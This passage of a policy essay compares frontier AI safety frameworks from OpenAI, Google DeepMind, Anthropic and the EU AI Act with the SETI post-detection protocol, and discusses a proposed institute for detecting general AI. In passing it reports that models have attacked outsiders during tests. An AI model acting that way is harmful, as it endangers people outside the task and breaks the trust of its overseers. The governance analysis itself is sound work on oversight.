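The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development. An internal safety group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly and judges that relaxing them will not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This exception reflects the same concern about careless competitors that Anthropic has.

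The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels. If the gap is wide enough, this gives the company time to prepare safeguards before a model becomes dangerous. Before releasing a model that has reached a critical level, the company must review a written case for its safety.

The European Union's AI Act takes part of the decision away from the companies. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Unless the developer can show that its model is an exception, it must test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can order them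 to withdraw a model.

The number of operations has the same weakness as Carrigan's limit of a hundred kilobytes for an alien message. It is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, since a smaller model trained on better data may be more capable than a larger one. It is still useful as a trigger for closer examination, because a company cannot easily dispute it. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act is less strict. Companies that sign it agree to proceed only if the systemic risks are acceptable, but they write their own criteria for acceptability.

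| Protocol | Trigger | Who decides | Who must prove what | Ruled out in the meantime | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SETI Declaration, 2026 | A possible detection | Discoverers; UN consultations for replies | Discoverers, that the signal is alien | Replying | Reputation |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A capability that the company finds or expects | Chief executive and scaling officer | The company, that the risk is justified | Nothing automatically | Outside reviews, reports by staff |
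| OpenAI, April 2025 | High or Critical capability | Company leadership | The company, that its safeguards are sufficient | Release, or at the Critical level development, without safeguards | Oversight by the board |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | An alert threshold | Internal review bodies | The company, that release is safe | Release at a critical level without a review | Internal oversight |
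| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | The developer, under the Commission's supervision | The developer, that its model is an exception or that it has met its duties | Marketing a model without meeting those duties | Fines and withdrawal |

GovAI says the companies' frameworks provided a foundation for the EU's rules and for laws in California and New York. California's law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, or face fines. A voluntary protocol can therefore become legally binding later, and vague promises in it will then be harder to enforce than specific ones.

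### An institute to detect general AI

In *Policymakers Should Use the SETI Model to Prepare for AI Doomsday Scenarios*, Castro, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, argues that AI policy should imitate SETI more directly. He compares the danger of superintelligent AI to that of an alien invasion, which is also hypothetical and potentially catastrophic but does not paralyse policy on radio or space. He proposes an institute for detecting artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. The institute would seek agreement on the signs of AGI, design tests for it, advise researchers on how to respond if they found it, and collect reports from companies and whistleblowers. Participation would be voluntary.

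Some of this would be useful. METR, Anthropic and Cotra interpreted much the same evidence differently, even though the threshold was written down. An institute with no model to sell could choose definitions before a company's revenue depended on them. It could also give American and Chinese researchers a common reference point, as Castro hopes.

The comparison with SETI is limited because astronomers search for something whose existence they cannot affect, while AI developers build what they are looking for. A model's abilities also develop unevenly, so it may be able to find flaws in a bank's software long before it meets anyone's definition of general intelligence. Safeguards against particular dangers need not wait for agreement on whether a model counts as general. Castro saw no need to manage AGI before anyone knew whether it was possible, and thought that the models of the time were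 not the ones provoking fears for humanity's survival, but models have since attacked outsiders during tests.

Astronomers and AI companies also have different incentives. An astronomer who finds aliens becomes famous by publishing the data, while a company that discovers a faster way to build AI has strong reasons to keep the evidence to itself, as METR found. An institute that depended on voluntary reports would probably hear least from the companies with the most to report. It would need a legal right to see their models and records, which would make it more like a regulator than like the SETI Institute.

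### Rules worth exchanging

AI companies could borrow the standard that the Declaration sets for astronomers who claim a detection. Under Principle 1, more than one organisation should check the claim with different instruments, and under Principle 3, astronomers should publish a peer-reviewed report with the underlying data. Companies should apply this standard when they claim to have found nothing dangerous. Some data would have to stay private, but several outside groups could still examine it separately, each with its own tests and the right to publish its conclusions without the company's permission.

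The ban on replies also has a counterpart for AI companies, because publishing a model's parameters is as irreversible as transmitting a reply. A company could promise not to publish the parameters of any model above a given threshold until it had consulted people outside the company and outside its country. Unlike a general pause, this would let the company sell access to the model in the meantime.

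SETI scientists have more to gain from the exchange. Their protocol could tie specific safeguards to specific stages, as the companies' frameworks do, for instance by requiring an isolated computer before anyone runs code that they cannot rewrite. It could adopt the cannot-rule-out rule, so that scientists treat any unexplained block of data as a program until someone shows that it is something else. It could also name a person to make decisions in the first week, before a subcommittee has time to meet.

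Precise rules make small failures visible. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late. It could identify the delay only because its policy set a three-month interval for testing. The phrase "precautionary protocols" gives astronomers no deadline, so no one could identify a similar delay in following them.

The companies' practice of constant revision is less worth copying. Anthropic amended its policy four times between April and July 2026, whereas the Declaration went 21 years and then 16 years between versions. Frequent changes help a developer keep up with its models, but they also let the developer move a threshold that a model is about to reach. A ban on running alien code should be harder to change, especially after a message has arrived and people have read the promises meant to tempt them.

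The companies also pay people to attack their safeguards. SETI scientists could do something similar by sending one another a mock message with a language lesson, an attractive offer and a large program containing a hidden but harmless trap. The organisers would then count how many groups ran the program before understanding it.
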